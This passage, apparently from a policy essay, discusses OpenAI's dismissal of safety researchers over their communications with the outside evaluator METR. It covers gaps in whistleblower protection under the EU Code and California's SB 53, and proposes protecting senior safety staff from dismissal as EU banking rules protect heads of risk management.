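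The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dismissals and the disagreement about them are established, but the reasons for the dismissals are not. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reason to protect details of its models, and an employee can mishandle confidential information while trying to make a system safer. A company can also apply a reasonable policy more strictly to people who have become inconvenient. It would help to know what the policy said, what the researchers shared, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar conduct.

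Even a justified dismissal can make the remaining staff less willing to challenge the company internally if they can't tell what is allowed. An employee who isn't sure whether she may answer an evaluator's question will probably say less than she should. OpenAI could measure this with the kind of anonymous survey the Code suggests, and publish the results.

The legal protections fit this dispute badly. The Code's example of non-retaliation concerns people who give information to competent authorities. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. METR is neither a competent authority nor one of the recipients SB 53 lists. A researcher who raises a concern with an outside evaluator may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to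 the attorney general, even if the company invited the evaluator and the evaluator is better able to judge the concern.

Companies could fix part of this themselves by writing down which employees may speak freely to evaluators and what they must keep secret. They could also adopt a rule from EU banking law, under which a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise its executives. If senior safety staff at AI companies had the same protection, the managers whose decisions they question could not dismiss them without that approval.
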